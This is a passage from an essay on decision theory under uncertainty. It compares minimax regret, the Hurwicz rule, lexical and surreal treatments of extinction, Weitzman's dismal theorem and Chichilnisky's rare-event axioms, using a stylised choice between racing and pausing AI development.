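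Nearly doomed states are harder to handle. Suppose payoffs can only be between 0 and 5 in some states, because a few people survive at best, and between 50 and 100 in others. The axioms don't settle which states the leader should attend to. Under minimax regret, the better states will usually determine the choice, since regret in the bad ones can't exceed 5 points. Someone who thinks the bad states are by far the most likely may find that perverse, but the axioms don't take likelihood into account.

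### Which options are available

The natural defence of menu dependence is that a forgone option is a real loss. If H is the true state, a leader who races misses an outcome worth 95 when the programme is available, but only 60 when it is not. The mistake is bigger when the programme is available, so it seems reasonable for the rule to assign it more regret.

But a leader who pauses misses the programme too. Adding it raises the regret of both racing and pausing in H by 35 points, so pausing is still 60 points better than racing in that state. The ranking changes only because racing's regret was already highest in H, while pausing's is highest in R. This looks a lot like the fault that Savage found in maximin, where an unavoidable tax determined the player's guess. Here the choice between racing and pausing depends on how far both fall short of a programme that the leader declines.

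A defender of minimax regret can answer that the rule aims to limit the worst mistake, and that the worst mistake is now 95 for racing and 70 for pausing. That aim is coherent, but it makes sense here only if the leader could actually have chosen the programme.

Halpern and Leung say the menu usually consists of the acts the decision maker can perform, though they also ask whether it should include plans that the decision maker's own earlier actions have ruled out. In AI policy, the available acts depend on who is deciding. A company can pause its own work but can't require its rivals to do the same. A government can fund a safety programme and propose a treaty, but it needs other governments to sign the treaty.

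Suppose the leader lists as an option an enforceable treaty that stops every rival and pays 60 in all three states. With racing and pausing as the alternatives, the treaty's largest regret is 40, so the rule picks it. If the other countries then refuse to sign, the leader learns that the treaty was never available, removes it and chooses again. If the crash programme is also unavailable, nobody finds out, because the leader never tries it.

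Suppose the programme would pay 95 in H if it succeeded and 40 if it failed. If researchers know that the odds are even, its payoff in H is the average, 67.5. Racing's largest regret is then also 67.5, below pausing's 70, so the rule picks racing again. If the odds are unknown, success and failure become separate states, racing's largest regret is 95, and the rule picks pausing. So a long shot with unknown odds can affect the decision more than a programme with a known even chance. The only way to prevent this is to leave out the state in which the long shot succeeds, on the grounds that it is too unlikely.

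An adviser who wants a pause therefore has a reason to propose an ambitious safety programme, even one that the leader will reject. An adviser who wants to race can respond with a plan to disable the reckless rival's project that yields 100 in R and 0 in E and H. Pausing's largest regret then rises to 100 while racing's stays at 95, so the rule selects racing again. The leader would carry out neither plan, so neither adviser would have to show that theirs could work.

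## The Hurwicz rule and the choice of an optimism index

A leader who uses the Hurwicz rule has less to fear from such advisers, because the rule scores each option from its own payoffs and takes no account of the rest of the menu. Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on mechanism design, proposed it in February 1951. An option's score is a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs:

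score of *c* = *a* × (best payoff of *c*) + (1 − *a*) × (worst payoff of *c*)

The weight *a* on the best payoff is the optimism index, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the rule is the same as maximin, and at 1 it compares only the best cases. Many authors use *a* for the weight on the worst payoff instead, so a published figure of 0.6 may correspond to 0.4 here. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, uses one convention in its words and the other in its formula.

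In the standard example, racing scores 100*a* and pausing scores 60*a*, so any index above 0 picks racing. More generally, if two options have the same worst payoff *w*, each scores *w* plus *a* times the gap between its best payoff and *w*, so the option with the higher best payoff wins for any index above 0. The rule therefore breaks maximin's tie by comparing only the best payoffs. An option that paid 100 in E and led to extinction in both H and R would beat one that paid 99 in E and H and led to extinction only in R.

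Now suppose that losing to the reckless rival would leave a damaged but surviving world, so that pausing is worth 20 in R instead of 0. Pausing then scores 20 + 40*a*, and the choice depends on the index, with pausing beating racing when the index is below one third. If the damaged world were worth only 1, pausing would win only with an index below about 0.02. This is an improvement on maximin, under which a one-point difference was enough to decide the choice.

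### Hurwicz's four premises

Hurwicz cared less about this formula than about the family of rules that depend only on best and worst cases. In some of these rules, the weights change with the size of the payoffs. Late in 1951 he published premises that lead to this family, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later helped him tidy them up. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, take complete ignorance to mean that no prior information singles out any state, and they don't assume a fixed list of states.

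Pettigrew gives a simplified version in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*. It has four premises:

- Ordering: if one option ranks at least as high as another, and that one at least as high as a third, then the first ranks at least as high as the third.
- Weak dominance: an option that is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high, and an option that is better in every state ranks higher.
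- Relabelling: it doesn't matter which states the payoffs occur in, so swapping an option's payoffs between states leaves its rank unchanged.
- Merging: if two options don't distinguish between a pair of states, treating the pair as one state doesn't change how those options rank.

These imply that two options with the same best and worst payoffs tie, and that an option whose best and worst payoffs are both better ranks higher.

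To prove this for three states, take 0 and 100 as the worst and best payoffs, though any two numbers would do, and compare (0, 0, 100) with (100, 100, 0). Each pays the same in the first two states, so we can merge those states, which leaves (0, 100) and (100, 0). These differ only in how the states are labelled, so they tie, and so does the original pair. Relabelling also makes (100, 100, 0) tie with (0, 100, 100), so (0, 0, 100) ties with (0, 100, 100). By weak dominance, an option (0, x, 100), with x between 0 and 100, can't rank below (0, 0, 100) or above (0, 100, 100). It therefore ties with both, and the middle payoff makes no difference.

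The standard example doesn't need the merging premise. Relabelling lets us swap racing's payoffs in H and R, which gives (100, 70, 0). Pausing is (60, 60, 0), so weak dominance ranks racing at least as high. A leader who accepts ordering, relabelling and weak dominance therefore can't prefer pausing, whatever they think about optimism. Relabelling is the premise to question, because it is reasonable only for someone with no reason to think H likelier than R, and people who want a pause usually think they have such a reason.

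*A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) reaches the same family of rules without using states, describing each option only by its set of possible outcomes. One of its two premises is that if every outcome of one option is better than every outcome of another, adding the same outcome to both must not reverse their ranking. Leaving aside catastrophe, racing might yield 100 or 70 and pausing 60, so racing is better, and adding catastrophe to both sets can't put pausing ahead. But the sets leave out the main argument for pausing, which is that in H it prevents the catastrophe that racing causes.

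### Which premise to give up

Weak dominance is slightly weaker than the usual dominance principle, which requires (0, 100, 100) to beat (0, 0, 100). The proof shows that these two options tie, so the usual principle contradicts ordering, relabelling and merging taken together.

The conflict matters in practice. For example, a leader who will race might be able to adopt a free security plan that prevents extinction in R, raising the payoff there from 0 to 70. The plan has no value under the Hurwicz rule, because the best payoff is still 100 in E and the worst is still 0 in H.

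The same conflict underlies Gustafsson's impossibility theorem. The Hurwicz rule, maximin and minimax regret all violate the stronger dominance premise, but Gustafsson would rather give up merging, as equal weighting does. If every plausible rule has to give up merging, the usual complaint that equal weighting does so is no longer a reason to prefer the Hurwicz rule.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, notes that philosophers have disputed several of these premises. Some think that risk-averse people may violate the stronger dominance premise, and that polite people may violate independence of added options. Schwarz replies that the contradiction remains even for someone who cares only about their own immediate pleasure, to whom neither exception applies. He suspects that every rule that really uses no probabilities is terrible, but admits that the theorem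 doesn't prove this.

The ordering axiom could also be dropped. The proof assumes that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. This need not hold, since a person may be unable to tell each cup of coffee in a row from the next and still notice that the last is sweeter than the first. Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, drop this assumption. The best and worst outcomes then determine the choice only to a first approximation, and the events in which the outcomes occur have a smaller effect.

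Pettigrew's own response is to widen the rule. In *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* he lists an option's payoffs from worst to best and gives each position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For three states, with payoffs x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃, the score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

This rule satisfies the stronger dominance premise as long as no weight is 0, so it now gives the free security plan some value. Racing still beats pausing in the standard example because it is at least as good in each position. In the altered example, the choice depends heavily on the middle weight. If that weight is 0, pausing wins when the weight on the best payoff is below one third. If the weight on the best payoff is 0, pausing wins when the middle weight is below two thirds.

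Pettigrew drops merging and adds premises about arithmetic, one of which is too strong as he words it. It requires that if option A ties with B, and C ties with D, then the sum of A and C ties with the sum of B and D, adding payoffs state by state. With two states, (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie because relabelling the states turns one into the other. Adding (1, 0) to both gives (2, 0) and (1, 1), which tie only if the best and worst payoffs have equal weight. With more states, the same argument makes all the weights equal. This is easy to fix by restricting the premise to options whose payoffs rank the states in the same order, since his proof needs it only for those.

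The decision maker still has to choose the weights. A commenter on Pettigrew's earlier post suspected that anyone who refuses to assign probabilities will have no principled way to weight the middle cases.

### Applying the rule to a range of probabilities

Hurwicz also suggested a version for people who know something about the probabilities. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) describes it as picking a point on the interval between an option's lowest and highest expected payoffs. The decision maker chooses the probability distributions that seem acceptable and finds each option's highest and lowest expected payoff across them. The option's score is *a* times the highest plus 1 − *a* times the lowest. If every distribution is acceptable, this is the original rule. Economists usually call the general version alpha-maxmin.

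Suppose the leader will say only that each state has at least some minimum chance. In the altered example, where pausing pays 20 in R, the switching point moves as that minimum rises:

| Minimum chance of each state | Pausing wins when the index is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| 10 per cent | 0.26 |
| 20 per cent | 0.08 |
| 25 per cent | never |

A modest judgment about likelihood can therefore make the index irrelevant.

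It is also hard to tell a person's optimism index from their range of probabilities by watching what they choose. Suppose people can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from a box with an unknown mix of two colours. Someone with an index of one quarter who thinks any mix is possible will value the bet like a known 25 per cent chance of winning. So will a complete pessimist who is sure that each colour makes up at least a quarter of the box. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst in the face of uncertainty* (2024) makes the general point that different pairs of index and probability range can give the same ranking of options.

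### Measured optimism indices

Researchers can still estimate an index if they assume something about the range. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, surveyed about 3,000 Americans. Respondents chose between a box with 50 purple and 50 orange balls and a box with an unknown mix, and could win $15 if a purple ball came up. The researchers then changed the mix in the known box, over as many as four rounds, to find the chance of winning from it at which each respondent valued the two boxes equally. The median was 47 per cent.

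In the first round, 52 per cent of people preferred the known box, 38 per cent preferred the unknown one, and 10 per cent were indifferent. With ten colours and only one winner, 60 per cent preferred the unknown box, and on average they valued it as much as a known 24 per cent chance of winning. So people who are cautious about an unknown chance of around one half may prefer an unknown chance when winning is unlikely.

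The typical index was 0.44 for gains and 0.54 for losses, although the losses were hypothetical. About 42 per cent of respondents contradicted an earlier choice in the consistency checks, but leaving out everyone who failed a check hardly changed the estimates. Earlier studies of students and Chinese investors, which Dimmock and colleagues cite, imply indices between 0.39 and 0.49. All of these indices are above one third, so the Hurwicz rule would pick racing in the altered example.

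People may not have a stable index to measure. In *Testing Hurwicz Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Grant and Yang (2023) tested a theory from *Hurwicz expected utility and subjective sources* (2015), in which a person's index stays the same whatever the uncertainty is about. They asked 48 students in Canberra to bet on the temperature there, the temperature in Paris and the attendance at a Barcelona football match. Across the whole group, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that the index was the same for all three, and it was close to constant for about 60 per cent of the students.

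Other experiments are less favourable to the rule. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, found that equal weighting predicted people's bets better than maximin or the Hurwicz rule. In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment* (2014), most subjects' choices were statistically consistent with their having definite probabilities and being neutral towards ambiguity.

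### Setting an index for a public decision

A government could adopt the public's measured index because it acts for the public, but a bet for $15 is a poor guide to how people would want someone to gamble with their lives. The measurements also depend on the order of the questions. When Dimmock and colleagues asked about ordinary risk first, the weight on the worst case rose by between 0.07 and 0.13, about the distance between an index of 0.44 and the switching point of one third. People also differ, and many of their indices must lie well below the average.

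The officials who make the decision could use their own attitudes instead. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference and found them generally averse to ambiguity, though not necessarily because they were reasoning badly. That is some reassurance about their competence, but it doesn't give them the authority to impose their own caution or optimism on everyone else.

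Another approach is to set an index as policy before looking at any table, and then apply it everywhere. This at least stops people from choosing the index that gives the answer they want. The index can also be checked against easier cases. In Sniedovich's example of the public facility, no protection costs between nothing and $16 million, and full protection always costs $12 million. The Hurwicz rule prefers no protection when the index is above one quarter. So a government that would buy full protection there but race in the altered example can't be using the same index in both.

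Some theorists think argument can settle the value of the index. Ken Binmore argues in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* that any index other than one half is irrational. With an index of one half, racing wins the altered example by 50 to 40.

A government that can't agree on a number could use an interval. Each option's score changes linearly with the index, so the government only needs to compare two options at the ends of the interval. If every member of a committee puts the index between 0.35 and 0.6, racing wins the altered example at every value they hold. If the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.5, pausing wins by 28 to 20 at 0.2 and racing wins at 0.5, so the rule doesn't rank the two. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst in the face of uncertainty* takes this approach furthest, ranking one option above another only if both the optimistic and the pessimistic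 comparison favour it. An interval seems the best of these methods for a choice that could end in extinction, because it shows whether the disagreement about optimism matters, but it will often leave the hardest choices undecided.

### Probability or attitude

The formula has the form of an expected payoff, with *a* as the probability of the best outcome, but the probabilities it implies for the states can differ between options. With an index of 0.44, racing's score in the altered example is its expected payoff if E has a 44 per cent chance, H 56 per cent and R none. Pausing's score is its expected payoff if R has a 56 per cent chance, and no one could consistently assign R both probabilities.

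*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes a subtler interpretation by Strat, who treats the weight on the worst case as the decision maker's own probability that the uncertainty will turn out badly. The index then measures how lucky the decision maker expects to be, with the same luck for every option. That assumption is odd for racing and pausing, because the reasons a race might go well have little to do with the reasons a pause might. Jaffray's version lets the index vary with the set of outcomes that remain possible. If a leader varied it according to how promising each option looked, the index would be a rough estimate of each option's chance of success.

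The evidence from Canberra fits the idea that the index is an attitude, since an estimate of likelihood should differ between the weather and a football crowd. But the index doesn't seem to be the same as an attitude to ordinary risk. Dimmock and colleagues found only a weak link between the two. Bleichrodt and colleagues found a moderate link in their main experiment and no significant link in their second.

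If the index is an attitude, it should stay fixed when the facts change, and that can lead to bad bets. Schwarz imagines finding a discarded plastic bag in a park. A companion offers you a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain green letters on it, in which case you owe a penny. You would refuse under maximin but accept under the Hurwicz rule with any index above about one in a hundred million. Now suppose the companion reverses the terms, so that you win the million only if the tetrahedron is there and otherwise pay £1,000. Under the Hurwicz rule, you would accept with any index above about 0.001. People who keep their index at 0.44 would therefore accept and almost certainly lose £1,000. They could avoid this by lowering their index because the tetrahedron is so unlikely, but then they would be using it as a probability.

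A defender can reply that the simple rule is only for complete ignorance, and that nobody is completely ignorant about litter. That is fair, but the leader isn't completely ignorant about AI either. The version with a range of probabilities can represent this partial knowledge, so the index can stay fixed while the range narrows. For instance, if the leader came to think that H had at least a 60 per cent chance, the rule would choose pausing in the standard example at every index.

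## When extinction counts as an unlimited loss

The standard example puts extinction at 0, only 60 points below a successful pause. If the payoffs also describe how the leader would gamble, the leader would accept up to a 40 per cent chance of extinction to trade a sure world worth 60 for a chance at the world worth 100. Most people think extinction is much worse than that, and some think no finite number is low enough.

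Suppose we replace each 0 with −*M*, where *M* can be as large as we like. With *M* at a million, the leader would accept only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of extinction for the same prize. The regrets become:

| | E | H | R | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0 | *M* + 60 | 0 | *M* + 60 |
| Pausing | 40 | 0 | *M* + 70 | *M* + 70 |

Racing still leads by 10, whether *M* is a hundred or a trillion. Each option has one state where it ends in an extinction that the other would have prevented, so *M* appears in both totals and cancels when we compare them. That leaves the 60 for a successful pause and the 70 for winning the race, so the verdict depends only on how good the surviving worlds are.

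This makes the result very sensitive to small changes in the estimated values. Suppose the reckless rival in R would take five years longer than the leader to build its AI, and those extra years of life are worth 15 points. Pausing's largest regret then falls to *M* + 55, and the rule picks pausing. When *M* is a million, a leader who races because of this rule is relying on having compared the values of two extinctions to within about one part in 100,000.

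Under the expected value rule, by contrast, the choice depends on probabilities as well as on *M*. If the probabilities of E, H and R are 55, 25 and 20 per cent, racing has the higher expected value when *M* is below 420, and pausing does when *M* is above it. As *M* grows, the comparison comes to depend almost entirely on whether H or R is more likely.

### Infinite losses and relative regret

If *M* is infinite, both largest regrets are infinite and the tie returns, because adding 60 or 70 to infinity makes no difference. In a doomed state, where extinction is unavoidable, we can't calculate the regrets, because that would mean subtracting minus infinity from minus infinity, which is undefined in ordinary arithmetic.

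We could try to get rid of *M* by using relative regret, which is an option's regret in a state divided by the best payoff available in that state. An advantage of this measure is that it doesn't require a point in R to be worth as much as a point in H. If every payoff in R shrank by a fifth, the relative regrets would stay the same.

With extinction at 0, however, racing loses 60 out of 60 in H and pausing loses 70 out of 70 in R, so both have a largest relative regret of 100 per cent and tie again. Any other payoff for extinction breaks the tie, and its sign determines which option wins. At 7, the largest relative regrets are about 88 per cent for racing and 90 per cent for pausing, so racing wins. At −6, they are 110 per cent for racing and about 109 per cent for pausing, so pausing wins. Relative regret is reliable only where the scale has a natural zero, as money does, and it isn't obvious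 that the value of a world has one.

### Pascal's wager and the coin toss

Assigning probabilities doesn't solve the problem with treating extinction as an infinite loss either, as Pascal's wager shows. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that a rational person should wager on God's existence by living in a way that fosters belief. If God exists, the reward is infinite, and an infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. The worldly pleasures a believer gives up are finite, so believing has the higher expected value however small that probability is.

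Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, develops an objection that Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff had raised earlier. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering outright, and so does wagering only if your lottery ticket wins. Even someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer has some chance of ending up a believer. Every action then has the same infinite expected value, so Pascal's argument gives no reason to prefer any of them.

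If extinction is infinitely bad, a pause with a one in a billion chance of extinction and a race with a nine in ten chance both have an expected value of minus infinity. This is absurd, and it counts against the arithmetic more than against the idea that extinction is incomparably bad.

The obvious remedy is to choose the action with the better chance of the infinite prize, a principle Hájek takes from George Schlesinger. For extinction, that means choosing the option less likely to cause it. Hájek finds the principle plausible but points out that Pascal never used it. The principle also requires judging whether H or R is more likely, which the leader was trying to avoid.

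### Ways of keeping extinction incomparable

Philosophers have proposed other values for salvation that avoid the coin-toss problem, and we can use them for extinction too. Each gives the following largest regrets in the standard example:

| Treatment of extinction | Racing | Pausing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite loss, however large | *M* + 60 | *M* + 70 | racing |
| Ranked first, with other goods second | extinction, then 60 | extinction, then 70 | racing |
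| Ratios measured from extinction | 1 | 1 | tie |
| An infinite number that allows subtraction | ω + 60 | ω + 70 | racing |

Philosophers call a ranking that puts extinction first lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order. Each outcome gets a pair of values, one for survival and one for everything else, and the second matters only when the first is equal. Racing and pausing each have one avoidable extinction, so they tie on survival. The leader then compares their second values, 60 and 70, and races. States in which both options lead to extinction don't affect the choice, because both options score the same there and have no regret.

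The drawback is the sharp line this draws between extinction and near-extinction. If a few people survive when the leader pauses in R, pausing causes no extinction regret, so it beats racing no matter how miserable the survivors are. A finite *M* lets the leader score that world as almost as bad as extinction, but the simple lexicographic rule doesn't. If the leader has probabilities, a one-in-a-billion difference in the chance of extinction also outweighs any difference in how well people live under that rule.

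Bartha and DesRoches (2021), in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, nevertheless use this ordering to state the precautionary principle precisely. Their model satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility except continuity, which requires that for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. In reply, Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that any such model permits circular choices, leads to paralysis, or makes the smallest possible difference in value have extreme consequences. The case of the few survivors looks like an example of the last problem.

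Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, compares outcomes by ratios instead of giving each one its own number. He picks a base point no better than any of the outcomes. An outcome's ratio is the chance of the best outcome, with the base point otherwise, that would be just as good as having that outcome for certain. If extinction is the base point, with a value of 0, and the best outcome is worth 100, then a sure 60 is as good as a 60 per cent chance of 100, so its ratio is 0.6. But someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad would refuse to swap the 60 for any gamble that risked extinction. For that person the ratio for 60 is 1, as it is for every outcome in which humanity survives, and the ratio for extinction is 0.

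This solves Hájek's problem. Racing now has an expected score of 1 minus the probability of H, and pausing has 1 minus the probability of R, so the leader chooses whichever option is less likely to end in extinction. In effect, Bartha supplies a theory for Schlesinger's principle. But without probabilities, the table contains only survival and extinction, and the options tie under minimax regret. The ratios have removed the differences between the surviving worlds that broke the tie before. Bartha acknowledges that a table measured against the best outcome loses information about lesser goods, and says we can recover it by comparing those goods with one another. The leader would need to make that comparison separately.

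The last approach uses the surreal numbers, constructed by the mathematician John Conway, which include infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. The simplest of these, ω, is larger than every whole number, but ω + 1 is larger than ω and ω/2 is smaller than ω. If extinction is worth −ω, the largest regret is ω + 60 for racing and ω + 70 for the alternative, so minimax regret favors racing by 10. The regret in a doomed state is ω − ω, which is 0. The hyperreal numbers, which also include infinite numbers, give the same results here.

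Hájek objects that these numbers misrepresent salvation, because Pascal thought nothing could be better than salvation, while ω + 1 is greater than ω. He thinks every repair faces a dilemma. If adding to infinity or multiplying it leaves it unchanged, the coin toss is as good as outright belief. If these operations do change it, salvation is no longer the best thing possible. Bartha designed his ratios to escape this dilemma.

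The objection has much less force for extinction. Nobody needs to think extinction is the worst possible outcome, since extinction after a century of misery is presumably worse. But ω behaves just like a very large *M*, so five extra years of life in R would reverse the verdict here too, even though the loss is infinite.

### Capping the loss and Weitzman's dismal theorem

The simplest repair is to require *M* to be finite, and the continuity axiom gives a good argument for this. A leader who would accept a one in a trillion chance of extinction in return for curing every disease must think extinction is finitely bad. The axiom doesn't determine how bad, though, and the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a lot can depend on that.

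In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) started from 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Allowing for further releases of greenhouse gases from thawing soils, he put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5 per cent, and above 20°C at about 1 per cent. He called these figures "unbelievably crude" and made their crudeness part of his argument.

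His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Climate damage reduces future consumption by an uncertain amount, and people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from a limited number of observations. Even if the outcomes follow a bell curve, not knowing its width makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be if it were known. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, meaning the probability of a disaster falls slowly as the disaster gets bigger.

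An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people when they are poorer. On a common assumption about risk aversion, it is worth 100 times as much as today if consumption falls to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth. If the scale of a disaster is measured by the number of tenfold falls in consumption, each doubling of that scale squares the value of an extra unit but, in the far tail, only divides the disaster's probability by a roughly fixed factor. The value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, however many observations people have, so the expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. It means that cost-benefit analysis based on averages can't produce a stable answer.

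To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption below which civilisation ends. The minimum depends on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of reaching it. People who value civilisation at 1,000 times current consumption per head would give up about 83 per cent of consumption to remove a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe. The figure is 33 per cent if they value it at 100 times consumption, and 98 per cent at 10,000 times. Weitzman argued that any cap makes the loss finite, but its size then depends heavily on the cap, which no one has good grounds for choosing.

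Nordhaus (2010) argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, thinks it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit. He is probably right, since there must be a limit to how much good an extra meal can do, but that limit could still be enormous.

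### Minimax regret applied to carbon taxes

Minimax regret may seem to avoid Weitzman's problem, since *M* cancels when the leader compares largest regrets. In *Climate Policy under Fat-Tailed Risk*, Anthoff and Tol (2010) applied it to the choice of a global carbon tax. They used FUND, a model with almost 900 uncertain parameters that links economic growth, emissions and climate damage in 16 regions up to 3000. They drew 10,000 random combinations of parameter values and ran each with 51 starting taxes, from $0 to $500 per tonne of carbon in steps of $10.

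Anthoff and Tol calculated the regret of every tax in each of the 10,000 worlds. They minimised percentiles of regret rather than the largest regret, because regret has no upper limit in the model and the largest value in a sample depends on which extreme worlds are drawn. The best tax was $100 for the median and the 75th percentile, $140 for the 90th, and $170 for the 95th, 99th and 99.5th. It fell back to $100 for the 99.9th, but that estimate rests on a handful of extreme runs, and they had little confidence in it. The tax with the highest average welfare was $120, although they doubted that the true average existed.

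So the fat tail didn't justify an unlimited tax. A modest tax made very bad outcomes less likely, but a starting tax of $500 made them more likely again by slowing economic growth. Like the leader in the standard example, the planner faces a possible catastrophe on both sides, but can choose among many taxes in between. The cautious form of racing, which avoids extinction in every state, would give the leader the same advantage, since its largest regret stays at 10 however large *M* is.

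A decision maker who uses percentiles still relies on probabilities. The 95th percentile of regret depends on how often each kind of world comes up in the sample, which depends on the probability distributions given to the 900 parameters. Anthoff and Tol say that most of these distributions rest on expert guesses. Their rule limits regret in all but the least likely worlds, so somebody still has to judge which worlds are least likely.

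They were also uneasy about regret because it can be small in worlds where disaster is nearly unavoidable, even though a slight improvement there might matter more than a large one elsewhere. They therefore tried minimising the risk within the bad tail directly, but the recommended tax ranged from $20 to $330 depending on where the tail began.

Anthoff and Tol had doubted that the average exists because of a statistical test designed for another purpose. Their 2021 paper, *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, used better tests on 100,000 runs of each of three climate models. It estimated how quickly the probability of extreme values falls for the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of emissions. In DICE and PAGE, the probability falls fast enough for the average to exist. In FUND, five of six estimates implied that the average doesn't exist when people discount future welfare by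 1 per cent a year, but all six implied that it does at 3 per cent. The 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon didn't rule out the Dismal Theorem.

Whether the theorem applies may therefore depend on the model and the discount rate. PAGE also has a thin tail partly because its modellers set upper and lower limits on its uncertain parameters, which excluded the most extreme worlds before anyone ran the test.

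## Axioms that give rare catastrophes decisive weight

Weitzman worried that a tiny chance of disaster could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, whereas Graciela Chichilnisky, an economist and mathematician at Columbia University, thinks standard decision theory gives a disaster no weight once its probability is small enough, however bad the disaster is. Her alternative still starts from probabilities, so it suits a leader who can estimate the chances of catastrophe but distrusts averages.

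### Arrow's cent and the continuity axiom

Chichilnisky traces the problem to an axiom that Kenneth Arrow called monotone continuity. It concerns a list of events, each contained in the one before, with no state belonging to all of them, such as "a number above 1", "a number above 2", and so on. If you prefer one option to another, the axiom requires you to keep that preference after any change of outcome confined to an event far enough down the list.

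In Arrow's example, most people prefer gaining one cent to gaining nothing, and gaining nothing to dying. The axiom implies that they should also prefer one cent with a sufficiently small chance of death to gaining nothing. Arrow admitted that "this may sound outrageous at first blush", though the gamble looks better if the prize is a billion dollars.

Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, proves that when payoffs have upper and lower limits, changing the outcomes in a sufficiently rare event cannot reverse a strict expected-utility ranking of two options. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 100 and one option averages 10 points more than another. Changing the outcomes in an event with probability *p* can move each average by at most 100*p*, so it can close the gap by at most 200*p*. If *p* is below 5 per cent, the ranking stays the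 same, even if the better option now leads to extinction in that event.

Economists usually assume such limits because without them a bet can have an infinite expected payoff even though nobody would pay much for it. The assumption also makes extinction a finite loss.

### The axioms and the rule they yield

Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, shows that monotone continuity is equivalent to this insensitivity to rare events. She replaces it with three axioms:

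- Linearity and continuity: adding two options' payoffs state by state adds their scores, and options whose payoffs are close in every state get similar scores.
- Sensitivity to rare events: for at least some pairs of options, changes confined to events of arbitrarily small probability can reverse the ranking.
- Sensitivity to frequent events: the ranking can't depend only on events of tiny probability.

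Expected utility meets the first and third axioms but fails the second. Any rule that meets all three has the form

score = (1 − *w*) × (expected payoff) + *w* × (extreme term)

where *w* lies strictly between 0 and 1. The chooser has to supply this weight, much like the optimism index. (Chichilnisky's own symbol stands for the weight on the expected payoff.)

The two terms use different kinds of measure. If the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, they can have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. All the states after number 20 together have a probability of about one in a million. This measure is countably additive, which means that the weight of the whole equals the sum of the weights of its parts, even when there are infinitely many.

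The extreme term uses a purely finitely additive measure, which gives every finite group of states a weight of 0 but the whole list a weight of 1. The states after any given state therefore have a total weight of 1. If an option's payoffs approach a fixed value further down the list, the extreme term can be that value.

Suppose a safe option pays 10 in every state, and each alternative pays one amount in the first 20 states and another from then on. With *w* at 0.2, the scores are roughly:

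| Option | Expected payoff | Extreme term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every state | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12, then 0 | 12 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 13, then 0 | 13 | 0 | 10.4 |
| 5, then 40 | 5 | 40 | 12 |

The safe option beats the second one, and would even if the disaster began at state 1,000 instead of state 21. But raising the reward from 12 to 13 makes the same risk acceptable. Chichilnisky regards this flexibility as an advantage. Someone might refuse any chance of death for a cent but accept a small chance for a billion dollars, or for a medicine that could cure their cancer.

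The result in the last row is less welcome, because it means giving up a sure 10 for a one in a million chance of 40. Chichilnisky presents the extreme term as a response to fear, but her axioms don't distinguish between rare disasters and rare jackpots, so a chooser has to deliberately apply the term to disasters.

She supports the approach with evidence that extreme fear engages different parts of the brain from ordinary deliberation. That may help explain how people choose, but a government might reasonably want to avoid choosing that way.

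### One lethal pill in a billion

In February 1998, researchers e-mailed the members of a French research centre in quantitative economics and asked them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Anyone who swallowed a pill and survived would receive a million francs (€152,450) tax-free. *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) reports that 33 of the 64 respondents said they would refuse. On a simple expected-value calculation, each of them valued their own life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output. Other studies usually find values between $1.7 million and $7 million. Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 84 per cent of the group had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics.

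The researchers repeated the question in January 2009 with 57 of the original respondents and 63 new ones, and 77 of the 120 refused. Among the original respondents, twelve had switched from accepting to refusing and three had switched the other way. Nine of these fifteen had become parents or had another child since the first survey. One who now accepted said they took much bigger risks in everyday life without any such reward.

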